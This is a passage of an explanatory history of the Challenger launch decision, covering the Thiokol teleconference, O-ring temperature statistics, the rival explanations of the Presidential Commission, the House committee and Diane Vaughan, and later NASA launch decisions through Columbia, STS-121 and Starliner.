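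Mulloy complained that Thiokol was trying to create a new launch criterion "on the eve of launch", after 24 flights under the existing ones. With a limit of 53 degrees, he said, NASA might not be able to launch until April. It is reasonable to distrust rules written in the last hours of a countdown, mainly because people under pressure may relax a limit. Thiokol's limit was stricter. It would have delayed the launch, and managers could have re-examined it the following week.

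If the launch commit criteria had included a limit of 53 degrees, the launch team would have checked it during the countdown, and launching below a hard limit would have required a waiver. Thiokol's limit was only advice from a contractor to a project manager, so the company could withdraw it the same evening without anyone at Level II hearing about it. Gene Thomas, the Launch Director, told the Commission that he would have expected such a limit to be in the criteria and that, with that information, "we wouldn't have launched".

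### The caucus

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer privately. Before the line went silent, McDonald urged him to consider Hardy's point about the secondary ring. Hardy and Mulloy took McDonald's remark as support for launching. The caucus lasted about half an hour and included around ten engineers and four managers: Kilminster, Lund, Calvin Wiggins and Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah operations.

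Boisjoly testified that Mason began by saying they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from 51-C. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly said no engineer spoke in favor of launching before or during the caucus. Lund and Mason remembered a calm discussion of the facts that left a judgment for managers to make.

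Mason said the caucus had clarified that a ring could lose 0.125 inches, about three times the erosion on 51-C, and still seal. The tests behind that figure showed how much rubber a ring could lose, but Boisjoly worried that a cold ring might not seal in time.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. He then faxed a signed statement conceding that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary ring than on 51-C. He called the temperature data "not conclusive" for predicting blow-by. He justified launching by citing the erosion margin and claiming that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not.

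Reinartz asked everyone on the line whether they disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly believed that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and decide for themselves, and felt he had done all he could. McDonald was sitting across from Reinartz and had spent the caucus arguing for a delay. In Alabama, a propulsion engineer named Ben Powers had also told his supervisor and the booster's chief engineer that he was concerned, but he had not told Hardy. All sites had muted their lines during the caucus, so Marshall's managers had not heard the dispute in Utah. Hardy later said of the recommendation to launch, "I would not have accepted it," testifying that this would have been his response if Kilminster had told him the engineers were still opposed.

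A go/no-go poll might have revealed the disagreement within Thiokol. Reinartz only invited people to object, after their own company had announced its position. Hardy said it was not typical to ask for a vote count when a senior official presented a contractor's view, and Mulloy left it to Kilminster to resolve disagreements among Thiokol's departments. With this approach, NASA could not tell whether a company was unanimous or divided.

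After the call, McDonald tried again to stop the launch, telling Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel it because of the O-rings, the ice on the pad and the rough seas facing the recovery ships. He also said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's qualified range. They told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points as advice.

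### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly said a colleague had best summed up the meeting by saying that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said the position in a readiness review was usually the exact opposite. Lund gave the same account when Rogers asked why he had changed his mind when he switched from an engineering role to a management role. Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, Lund said, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The company's managers looked for proof that the motor would fail and could not find any. Lund said he should have noticed the reversal but did not.

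Hardy and Mulloy both denied reversing the burden of proof. They told the Commission that they always probed a contractor's data, whatever the recommendation, and Mulloy said he would have questioned a recommendation to launch just as hard. Ride suggested that both accounts could be sincere. Contractors were used to NASA asking whether they were sure it was safe to launch, so similar questions about a recommendation not to launch could have felt like pressure to withdraw it, even if nobody intended that.

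Whatever Marshall's managers intended, the uncertainty counted in favor of launching, and the better evidence for this is what they accepted at the end of the night. Arthur Walker, another member of the Commission, asked what Mulloy would have done if Kilminster had recommended launching simply because the engineers lacked solid data. Mulloy said he would have asked how anyone could recommend that without solid data. Yet Kilminster admitted in his fax that the temperature data were inconclusive, and Mulloy found the fax satisfactory. When Ride asked Mulloy whether he thought he had data showing that it was safe at these temperatures, he answered "No", and said he had only recited the available data and asked Thiokol to consider it. Under the normal rule, that answer would have been enough to postpone the launch.

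### What the flight data could have shown

The Commission found that the managers had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees. No trend stands out among these flights, because damage appears at both ends of the range. The comparison left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which were warm.

| Joint temperature | Flights | Field joint damage | Damage in any field or nozzle joint |
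|---|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 20 | 3 | 10 |

The 20 warmer flights include STS-4, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the other 23 flights would all be among the seven with field joint damage is about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the dividing line at 65 degrees comes from looking at the results. Including nozzle joints, as in the last column, makes the pattern much weaker and raises the chance to about 1 in 9. The weaker pattern helps explain why Hardy could say there had been more blow-by at higher temperatures. He was counting incidents, and there had been many more warm flights.

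The Commission went further and wrote that damage was almost certain below 65 degrees, which is a lot to conclude from four flights. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made a more careful estimate in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with another quantity. Each Shuttle had six field joints. If *p* is the chance of damage to the primary ring in one of them and *T* is the joint temperature in Fahrenheit, the fitted equation is:

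log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*T*

The estimated chance of damage per joint is about 5 percent at 70 degrees, 26 percent at 53 degrees, and 82 percent at 31 degrees, the Commission's figure for Challenger's joints. At 82 percent, about five of the six joints would be expected to be damaged. At 63 degrees, the chance of damage to at least one joint is a little under half, well below the Commission's near certainty.

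Every earlier Shuttle with damaged O-rings had survived, so Dalal and colleagues also estimated the chances that gas would get past the primary ring and that the secondary ring would fail too. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at no less than 13 percent at 31 degrees, compared with at least 2 percent at 60 degrees.

These figures are rough. The coldest earlier flight was 22 degrees warmer than Challenger, so the estimate assumes that the curve keeps the same shape far outside the data. Only seven flights had any field joint damage, the equation treats the six joints as independent, and there was very little evidence about how often a secondary ring would fail. The three authors had years to work on the problem, far longer than the afternoon Thiokol's engineers had.

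That night, the engineers could still have made the simple comparison of all flights and presented it with their bench tests of cold rubber. Boisjoly did present those tests, and he told the teleconference that he and Thompson had been trying to get more such data since October.

The engineers could not have proved that the joint would fail. No one had tested a flight joint at 31 degrees, and several motors fired on the ground at 40 to 49 degrees had shown no O-ring damage. Richard Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that if he had proved that all the seals would fail, he would have been wrong, because five of Challenger's six field joints held. Even the 1989 estimate would not have met the standard Lund felt he faced, since it left as much as an 87 percent chance that the joints would hold. If NASA had instead had to show that the launch was safe, a 13 percent chance of losing the crew would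 have been enough to stop it.

### Reinartz's decision not to tell Level II

Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had personally decided not to take the matter to Aldrich. He explained that no launch criterion had been violated, that Thiokol and Marshall had examined the concern fully, and that everyone on the call appeared to agree in the end. Mulloy also considered it a resolved Level III issue, of a kind that projects often handled without telling Aldrich or Moore. But neither man could recall another case in which a contractor had advised against a launch and then changed its mind, which was in itself a reason to tell someone more senior.

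Marshall's managers phoned Aldrich, the program manager, at about 11:30 that night about the boosters' parachutes, because the advisory criterion on recovery weather required them to discuss it with him. They did not mention the O-rings, for which there was no criterion. The written rules therefore required them to consult him about recoverable equipment but left a question about the crew's lives to Marshall.

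At about 5 a.m., Reinartz and Mulloy told Lucas that Thiokol had raised a concern and they had resolved it, and showed him Kilminster's fax. Lucas was outside the launch decision chain, and General Donald Kutyna compared telling him to reporting a fire to the mayor instead of the fire department. Thomas, Aldrich, Moore and Kennedy's director, Smith, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. At the end of the February hearings, Rogers called the decision process "clearly flawed". The next day, Lucas and four Marshall colleagues told reporters they still thought the process was good, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

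### Ice on the pad

The second dispute, about ice on the launch tower, did reach Aldrich, but in a form he did not recognize as an objection. Crews normally drained the pad's water pipes before a freeze. The launch was too close for that, so they let the water trickle, which they had never done before. The wind and cold turned it into large amounts of ice on the tower.

Rockwell agreed with NASA that ice falling from the tower would probably not reach the vehicle. It was more worried about ice on the launch platform, which the engines might throw upward, and about ice that the boosters might suck in as they lit. Rocco Petrone, president of the Rockwell division responsible for the Orbiter, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company felt it was "not safe to launch".

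Rockwell's message was weaker by the time NASA heard it. At the 9 a.m. meeting of the Mission Management Team, Robert Glaysher of Rockwell first said that the company could not "100 percent assure" a safe flight, then said simply that it could not assure one. His colleague Martin Cioffoletti said that they did not have enough data to be sure nothing would hit the vehicle. Aldrich remembered that Glaysher would not give an unqualified "go" but accepted NASA's analysis and did not ask for a delay. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of Shuttle engineering, said it did not sound like Rockwell's usual way of saying no-go.

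Lamberth and two other NASA managers judged that ice was unlikely to rebound into the Orbiter and recommended launching. Aldrich agreed, subject to a final inspection of the pad. Rockwell's managers did not call Aldrich again, although NASA had asked anyone with a weather objection to contact him or Moore. The Commission thought launching that morning was inadvisable because of the ice. It also said that NASA should have told the crew about the ice, which they would have had to run across to reach the escape baskets in an emergency.

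Between 7 and 9 a.m., inspectors on the pad had also measured the surface of the boosters with an infrared thermometer. The left booster was at about 25 degrees, and the right one, whose joint would fail, was at about 8 degrees near its lower end. The inspectors did not report the readings, because no launch criterion covered surface temperature. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m.

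## Explanations of why the reviews did not stop the launch

In 1986 two official inquiries studied the same records and gave different reasons why nobody had stopped the Challenger launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident stressed warnings that never reached top managers. A committee of the House of Representatives disagreed, saying that those managers had received plenty of warnings and misjudged them. Later, historians of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center argued that its managers had been sincere, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had largely followed its own rules. The disagreement matters in practice because better reporting does not help managers who already have the facts but misjudge them.

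### Poor communication or poor judgment

The Commission directed its criticism of communication mainly at Marshall. It blamed "a tendency at Marshall to management isolation" for keeping safety information about 51-L from the rest of the program, and found that Marshall's project managers felt more accountable to their own center than to the program's managers. It also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in the Marshall center history *Power to Explore*, quotes and disputes these findings.

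Besides failures in communication, the Commission found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted escalating risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, since each safe flight with damaged seals became a reason to relax the standard for the next one. The Commission also criticized NASA for tracking only anomalies that fell outside past experience, because a serious problem could then drop out of the reports by recurring.

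The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) accepted most of this, and agreed that Marshall should have passed on Thiokol's concerns about the cold. But it wrote that the "fundamental problem was poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top people at NASA and its contractors. Its main evidence was that every level of management had heard about the erosion. Robert Thompson, a former Shuttle program manager, told the committee that some problems are subtle but that this one "was standing up and shouting pretty loudly". After the August 1985 briefing at headquarters, nobody from NASA or Thiokol proposed grounding the Shuttle. They chose to keep flying it during a 27-month program of improvements.

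The committee thought the readiness reviews were exceptionally thorough. It argued that no review could be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that managers had already accepted as a risk. The committee took a narrower view of the purpose of a review than the Commission did, and it placed the failure earlier, when managers decided that erosion was acceptable.

### Sincere confidence and gradual drift

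The Marshall historians object that the Commission dismissed the testimony of the center's engineers and managers. In the historians' account, these people had studied the joint, concluded that it was not hazardous, begun to improve it, and reported all this to their superiors. In July 1985, for example, Marshall ordered 72 steel case segments with a lip that would keep the joint from opening. The historians say that Marshall's staff sometimes left out contrary evidence because they were confident, not because they were hiding anything. Marshall's managers also said that nobody on Thiokol's seal team had told them the flights should stop, and the memos containing the team's strongest warnings never left the company.

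This explanation defends the managers' honesty more than their engineering. Power to Explore concedes that their certainty "rested on weak engineering analysis". Mulloy came to agree, saying in a 1988 interview that if engineers had made one fatal error, it was accepting the damage on 51-B. The managers' sincerity also does not explain how so many capable people stayed confident while the damage got worse.

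Vaughan had studied corporate misconduct and expected to find it at NASA when she investigated why the reviews did not stop the launch. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, describes the research behind her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, and quotes her. She examined 122,000 pages of NASA material and 160 interviews from the Commission's investigation, and conducted interviews of her own. She then closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all were "completely in accordance with NASA rules".

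Vaughan's explanation centers on the normalization of deviance, her term for a group gradually accepting as normal what its own standards once counted as a fault. The standard for the O-rings shifted from allowing no damage to allowing damage like that on earlier flights. Each decision to fly had a technical argument behind it, but together the decisions made up "an incremental descent into poor judgment". She rejected the comparison to Russian roulette because analysis and safe flights had convinced both engineers and managers that flying was safe.

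She added two other causes and argued that no single cause was sufficient. One was NASA's "culture of production", in which people saw compromises among cost, schedule and safety as a normal part of the job. The other was "structural secrecy", in which a large organization loses detail as information moves up the hierarchy and between its parts, even if nobody conceals anything.

The House committee's hearings support her claim that the drift affected engineers as well as managers. NASA had called off 61-C, the flight before Challenger's 51-L, four times for reasons unrelated to temperature. It was colder than 53 degrees on several of those attempts and in the low 40s on the first. Neither McDonald nor the flight's commander, Robert Gibson, recalled anyone raising a concern about the cold. Some earlier attempts to launch 51-L had also been below 53 degrees, and when a congressman asked McDonald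 why nobody had discussed temperature then, he replied, "I can't answer that." Boisjoly said that nobody had expected such cold weather before the seals were fixed. The committee thought Thiokol would probably not have objected on January 27 either if NASA had not asked.

Leon Ray at Marshall and the seal engineers at Thiokol had objected in writing. Normalization of deviance describes how the official judgment changed, but it explains less well why the people who disagreed could not reverse the change. John Miller, who signed Ray's memos, gave one reason. He said that when managers did not act on a concern, someone in his position did not "push the point and try to back them in a corner".

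### Did the waivers break the rules?

Mulloy's six waivers of the O-ring launch constraint are a good test of Vaughan's claim. Vaughan thought the commissioners had mistaken a formal procedure for the reckless "waiving" of requirements. She has a strong case on procedure, because Mulloy had the authority to grant the waivers and NASA required the organizations responsible for project management, engineering and quality to review and approve each one.

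The grounds for the waivers are harder to defend, since Marshall's guidelines called for a reason to think the damage would not recur, and Mulloy had none. Following a rule also offers little protection if the people applying it understand it loosely. The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA's levels of management had no shared understanding of what a launch constraint was or how to waive one. NASA staff suggested to the committee that "launch constraint" was a poor name for what was really a flag to discuss a problem at the next review.

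Marshall's failure to report the constraint was a clearer breach. In 1983 the program office in Houston had stopped requiring Marshall to report problems with hardware that was Marshall's responsibility alone, except for Criticality 1 items, which included the joint. The House committee also thought that Reinartz might have violated NASA's readiness review policy by not telling Moore about the teleconference. But it doubted that ignorance of the constraint had much effect, because the managers who did not know about the constraint did know about the erosion.

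### Would better-informed managers have stopped the launch?

The committee found no evidence that telling Aldrich or Moore about the teleconference would have changed the outcome. Aldrich relied on Marshall for advice about the boosters, and by the end of the night both Marshall and Thiokol's management favored launching. The committee cited the dispute over ice, in which Aldrich had followed NASA's own technical managers despite Rockwell's doubts. Reinartz also doubted that a call to Aldrich would have stopped the launch.

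The comparison with the ice is useful but imperfect, because Rockwell never recommended a delay, whereas Thiokol had done so in writing and then reversed itself within a few hours. Aldrich might have asked why Thiokol changed its position and learned that the engineers still objected. Several witnesses said that they or others would have stopped the flights if they had understood the problem, but they were speaking after the accident. One of them, the astronaut John Young, explained why information alone might not be enough. He asked whether an astronaut would really refuse to fly if an engineer reported that some turbine blades were cracked but that tests had shown the engine would hold.

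The August 1985 briefing offers better evidence, and it supports the House committee on erosion. However, headquarters received incomplete information about temperature. Thiokol's briefing papers listed "resiliency" as a concern but left out the bench tests of cold rubber. McDonald accepted that the audience might have missed the connection with temperature. According to Power to Explore, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete from its conclusions a statement that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse.

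More information was lost before it reached Moore, who had not attended the briefing. His deputy, Michael Weeks, chaired the briefing and told him that the situation was acceptable. Weeks first testified that he had shown Moore the briefing papers, but later told the committee's staff that he had not. He also had not told Moore that Thiokol wanted to speed up work on the seals. Moore said that if he had seen the papers, he would have appointed a team of experts to study the problem. He thought he would have grounded the fleet only if he had known what he learned after the accident.

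Each inquiry is therefore right about a different part of the problem. Managers at every level knew about erosion and accepted it, so better communication about it would probably not have grounded the Shuttle. The Commission's explanation is stronger for the evidence about cold, which mostly did not get beyond Marshall. Nobody can know what Moore or Aldrich would have done with that evidence, and the House committee's finding shows only that the committee had no proof they would have acted differently.

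### Schedule pressure

NASA had promised frequent, inexpensive flights, and the House committee accepted that Congress and the White House had encouraged it. The Shuttle cost about $1.2 billion a year to maintain however often it flew, plus roughly $60 million for each flight. At eight flights a year, that comes to about $210 million per flight, compared with $110 million at 24 flights, the annual rate NASA was aiming for. It never came close to its plans:

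| Fiscal year | Flights predicted in 1976 | Flights planned in August 1983 | Flights achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 1985 | 58 | 12 | 8 |

The effort to catch up strained the whole program. Overtime under the contract for preparing Shuttles at Kennedy rose from 5.3 percent in April 1984 to 13.9 percent in January 1986, and one team leader worked more than 80 hours a week for three weeks in a row. NASA cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million its managers wanted for Orbiter spare parts and other logistics, and technicians had to take 45 parts from other Orbiters to get Challenger ready.

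On January 6, 1986, during an attempt to launch 61-C, operators accidentally drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the External Tank. They had been at their consoles for 11 hours, on the third day of 12-hour night shifts. The countdown stopped 31 seconds before liftoff, and without that hold the Shuttle might not have reached orbit. The incident supports the Commission's finding that the system had no margin left for unforeseen hardware problems, although it did not cause the joint to fail.

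The pressure also led Thiokol to give upcoming flights priority over the seal redesign. According to an analysis by Vaughan, Thiokol's contract offered fees of up to 14 percent for low cost and timely delivery but at most 1 percent for its safety record, although losing a mission would have brought a large penalty. To get extra money for the seal team, Thiokol would have had to request an engineering change, which would have meant admitting that its design had failed.

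The concern with cost went back to the choice of contractor. In 1973 NASA's evaluators rated Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development. NASA chose Thiokol largely because its bid was the cheapest, and it judged that the technical weaknesses would be easy to correct.

There is less evidence that the schedule decided the argument on January 27. Crosswinds that day had caused the fourth postponement of 51-L, and Power to Explore describes the launch managers as tired. Mulloy asked Thiokol, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" This may have been bullying, or a complaint that a permanent limit of 53 degrees would rule out many winter launches. Either way, he brought the limit's effect on the launch schedule into a discussion about whether the seals would work.

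Thiokol also had a commercial reason to please NASA. In December 1985 the agency announced rules for bringing in a second supplier of booster motors, and Thiokol's contract was up for renewal. The Marshall historians say the Commission overlooked the bidding. Some commentators suspected that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for the President's State of the Union address, but Aerossurance notes that nobody ever proved it.

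Marshall's managers do not seem to have been determined to launch whatever the risk, since one of them was the first to ask about the cold and Hardy was unwilling to overrule Thiokol. The House committee nevertheless wrote that without operating pressure the flight could have been stopped that night. It argued much more convincingly that the pressure had kept the program from pausing months earlier to fix the joint.

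### What each explanation would change

If the main failure was communication, the remedy is to make sure objections reach the people in charge. The House committee wanted NASA to record key meetings and to require a clear statement of readiness from each main contractor just before launch. Under the existing practice, a contractor could "express concern" without recommending a delay. It would then avoid blame for a cancelled launch but still be on record as having warned NASA if the mission failed. More reporting also has a drawback. Managers told the committee's staff that they were copied on so many memos that they could easily miss an important one.

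If the reviews failed because of poor technical judgment, the remedy is better tests and stricter criteria. The committee recommended that NASA waive a constraint only on the basis of rigorous analysis or tests that the program manager understood and accepted. It also wanted anyone waiving a launch criterion to know why the criterion existed. On the morning of the Challenger launch, one manager had asked for a waiver of the 31-degree limit on air temperature. The air warmed up in time, so nobody had to decide, but the committee was concerned that two key managers had been prepared to waive the limit without thoroughly understanding it. Stricter criteria help less if a group has gradually come to accept damage, because the group can write that damage into its criteria, as NASA did with its 0.090-inch estimate of maximum erosion.

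Stopping drift requires a challenge from people who do not share the group's assumptions. NASA's safety, reliability and quality staff had fallen to about 500 professionals, 71 percent fewer than in 1970. Before the accident, the safety program lacked the expertise to question the engineers' view of the O-rings. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The House committee wanted NASA's new head of safety to have the authority to halt individual flights and the whole mission planning process.

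Independent reviews can also fail to stop a flawed design. Outside panels had examined the booster before the first flight and still allowed its joint to be used. Some people proposed giving astronauts a larger role, since their lives were at stake, but the astronauts who testified did not want responsibility for the final decision. Donald "Deke" Slayton, who had managed the astronaut corps, warned that crew commanders were usually willing to take more risk than their managers. He thought the crew needed someone more senior with "the guts to say 'no go'" for them.

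## Launch decisions at NASA since Challenger

NASA did not launch another Shuttle until September 29, 1988. By then it had redesigned the booster joint, adding a metal lip to limit rotation, a third O-ring, and electric heaters to keep the rings at 75 degrees or warmer. It had also changed how it decided to launch. The Associate Administrator for Space Flight still chaired the readiness review, but the head of the Shuttle program moved from Johnson to headquarters, where the field centers had less influence. Robert Crippen, an astronaut, became the first deputy director for operations, a new job that included managing the final launch decision and chairing the Mission Management Team.

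The Presidential Commission had also asked NASA to record its readiness reviews, to have the crew's commander or a representative attend them, and to write a policy on how managers impose and remove launch constraints. NASA gave its safety staff their own associate administrator, who reported directly to the head of the agency. These reforms dealt mainly with communication, making it harder for one center to keep an objection to itself, but they did less to correct the poor technical judgment that the House committee had blamed.

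### What happened to the Thiokol engineers

Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly told the Commission in February 1986 that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch. The company then took away much of McDonald's authority and kept Boisjoly away from NASA. Rogers rebuked Thiokol for this at a hearing in May, and members of Congress threatened its contracts. Thiokol restored McDonald's standing and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. He stayed with the company until 2001.

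Boisjoly went on sick leave that summer and never returned. Some colleagues blamed him for endangering their jobs, and a federal court dismissed his lawsuits against the company. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him an award in 1988, and he spent years lecturing on engineering ethics. Robert Ebeling retired soon after the accident and said 30 years later that he still blamed himself. McDonald recovered his career only because powerful outsiders intervened, and an engineer deciding whether to speak up could hardly count on such help.

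### Foam on STS-112

After Challenger, the Shuttle flew 87 missions before losing another crew on Columbia. Foam insulation kept falling off the External Tank, although the design requirements did not allow it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat the resulting damage as a maintenance problem that did not threaten the flight.

During the launch of STS-112 in October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off near the bipod (the struts that held the Orbiter's nose to the tank) and hit a booster. Spaceflight Now reported that managers asked engineers for redesign options but did not declare an "in-flight anomaly". That label would have required the program to resolve the problem, or formally justify flying with it, before the next launch. The deadline for the redesign work slipped until after Columbia's next flight.

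On October 31, the readiness review board for the next mission, STS-113, discussed the foam. The criterion was whether foam loss threatened the safety of the flight. The tank's managers argued that the risk was no higher than before, because nothing about the foam had changed and no earlier loss had endangered a Shuttle. The board accepted this, and STS-113 flew safely. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team during Columbia's last flight, called the argument "lousy" in an email she sent while Columbia was in orbit. The managers had compared STS-113 with previous flights but gave no reason to think that the risk on those flights had been acceptable.

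NASA also did not know how often this foam came off. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's findings, as compiled by Spaceflight Now, include losses from the left bipod ramp that the agency had missed. Counting Columbia's last flight, there were seven losses from that ramp in the 72 missions with usable pictures, or about one in ten. Managers were also under pressure to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by a fixed date, which the board called an artificial requirement.

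Eighty-two seconds after Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, a 1.67-pound piece of foam from the bipod ramp punched a hole in its left wing. The Shuttle broke apart during reentry on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The safety office created after Challenger had not prevented this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accidentʼs Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that Shuttle safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better.

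### Two "no-go" votes on STS-121

NASA's reforms after the Columbia accident included an independent technical authority. Some reviewers of its preparations to fly again thought its leaders had concentrated on the investigators' 15 return-to-flight recommendations and missed chances to fix deeper organizational problems. They wrote these observations, which SpaceRef published, before the next shuttle flight. On that flight, in July 2005, a one-pound piece of foam broke off the external tank, from a different place than on Columbia's last flight.

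Engineers removed the part responsible, but foam covers called ice/frost ramps remained over 37 metal brackets. A redesigned ramp did worse than the old one in wind tunnel tests. Engineers disagreed about what to do, and in April 2006 NASA Administrator Michael Griffin decided to fly the next mission, STS-121, with the old ramps, according to SpaceNews.

The criterion this time was a risk matrix, which rates hazards by likelihood and severity. NASA rated the ramps "probable/catastrophic", meaning that over about 100 flights their foam would probably cause catastrophic damage. The largest piece known to have come off weighed 0.09 pounds, but computer models suggested that pieces of up to 0.2 pounds were possible. *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006) reports that no Shuttle had ever flown with a system formally rated an unacceptable risk.

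The readiness review lasted two days and ended on June 17. Bill Gerstenmaier, the associate administrator in charge of space operations, polled the board, which had about 20 voters according to Kestenbaum (2006) and about 25 according to the Sun Journal. All said "go" except Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, who both crossed out the words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the flight certificate. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) quoted their handwritten notes. Both were "no go" because NASA might lose the vehicle, but neither intended to appeal. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reported that a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centers had also considered the risk unacceptable.

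Griffin gave his reasons at a press conference, recorded in SpaceRef's *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)* (2006). The Shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and neither of its two accidents had been due to them, so he doubted that "probable" was the right word. The flight record was weak evidence for this and could not rule out the engineers' rating. If the chance of a disaster were 0.7 percent per flight, a disaster would be slightly more likely than not over 100 flights, which fits the rating, but there would still be about a 45 percent chance of 114 flights without one.

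Griffin also proposed to fly the old ramps only a few times. NASA needed the Shuttle to finish the space station before the fleet retired in 2010. He openly accepted a "programmatic risk", saying that he would not want to continue the program after another major accident. But he did not think he was risking the crew, because if foam damaged the Shuttle, the astronauts could wait on the station for a second Shuttle, Atlantis, which NASA was preparing for a rescue.

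O'Connor and Scolese accepted this last argument, which marks the main difference from the O-ring decisions, since Challenger's crew had no refuge if a joint failed. The plan's weakness was that the rescue Shuttle would have flown with the same ramps. O'Connor acknowledged that there would be no time to change them and that NASA would have to decide again whether to accept the risk. Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17, so NASA never had to make that decision.

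### Current rules for certifying a crewed flight

NASA now buys flights to the space station from private companies, and its *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) sets out how the agency certifies these flights. The company must show that its vehicle is ready, and NASA examines the evidence, first at a review chaired by the Commercial Crew Program manager and then at an agency-wide review.

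| | Challenger, January 1986 | Commercial Crew plan, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair of the top review | Associate Administrator for Space Flight | Associate Administrator for Space Operations |
| Who must be polled | On the eve of launch, Reinartz only invited objections | All ten board members, including the chief engineer, the heads of safety and health, three center directors and the company's manager |
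| Dissent | Thiokol's objection stayed at Marshall | Anyone in the program can file a formal dissent and appeal as far as the Administrator |
| Waivers | Marshall's booster manager waived the O-ring constraint | A mission management team approves waivers of launch criteria, and NASA must accept any added risk to the crew |
| Records | No record of the seventh O-ring waiver | Signed poll checklist, minutes and an audio recording |

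Each NASA office involved endorses a set of statements that its work is complete. If unusual unfinished work prevents it from endorsing one, it files an exception that describes the problem, the risk to the flight and the expected completion date. Someone takes responsibility for the exception and presents it at the next higher review. An exception normally applies to a single mission, and NASA must settle it before the flight. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have kept the O-ring constraint within Marshall through six flights. But a board chair can also settle an exception by accepting the risk.

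A board member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or file a formal dissent. Board members must make sure the board hears and discusses any dissent. The chair and someone from the dissenter's organization then present both positions, and the facts they agree on, to more senior managers. This process would have suited Thiokol in January 1986, when its staff disagreed about launching Challenger.

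After the agency review, the company takes over much of the daily decision-making. SpaceX and Boeing each chair the mission management team for their own spacecraft. NASA has seats on both teams and must approve any risk to the crew beyond what the agency review accepted.

NASA splits certification of its own Moon rocket, the Space Launch System, into four parts. *Flight Certification Approach for NASA's Space Launch System* (Kress, Bordelon and colleagues, 2024) describes checks that the design meets its requirements, that the rocket as built matches the design, that the mission stays within what the design allows, and that people and procedures are ready. A board chaired by the program manager then signs a record of completion before the flight readiness review.

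The process is also explicitly meant to communicate the remaining risk. When a waiver or a failed requirement weakens a protection against a hazard, engineers reassess the hazard and escalate it to a higher level if the risk is large enough.

### Starliner, 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule launched with astronauts for the first time on June 5, 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams. As it approached the space station, five of its thrusters failed, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Ground tests later reproduced the problem, in which a Teflon seal heated up, expanded and restricted the flow of oxidizer. But according to SpaceNews, engineers could not predict how much the thrusters could fire on the way home before the problem recurred.

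On August 24, Ken Bowersox, the head of space operations, chaired an agency review to decide whether the astronauts should return in the Starliner capsule. NASA (2024) had earlier described this review as the place to present and reconcile formal dissents. Bowersox polled the station and crew programs, flight operations, the engineering, safety and medical authorities, an internal engineering and safety center, and four center directors, among others. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) reported that all of them favored bringing Starliner back empty. Boeing was willing to fly the crew home. Bowersox described the decision as very close, and NASA's officials had not agreed ten days earlier.

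NASA treated doubt about Starliner's thrusters as enough reason not to fly the crew home on it, without proof that they would fail. It said that "uncertainty and lack of expert concurrence" did not meet its requirements for human spaceflight. Lund and Boisjoly thought NASA had reversed this rule in January 1986. The rule was easier to follow with Starliner because the astronauts could stay on the station and go home in a SpaceX capsule, which they did in March 2025.

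Starliner landed safely in September 2024, but another thruster failed on the way down. NASA's investigation found that any crew aboard would have died if the thruster's one remaining backup had failed too. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the investigation in detail. NASA released the 312-page investigation report in February 2026.

The investigators were much more critical of the decision to launch. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heating problem, and the investigators concluded that NASA had mischaracterized how serious the problem was. The launch had gone through a formal certification process, but this did not ensure that people judged the evidence well.

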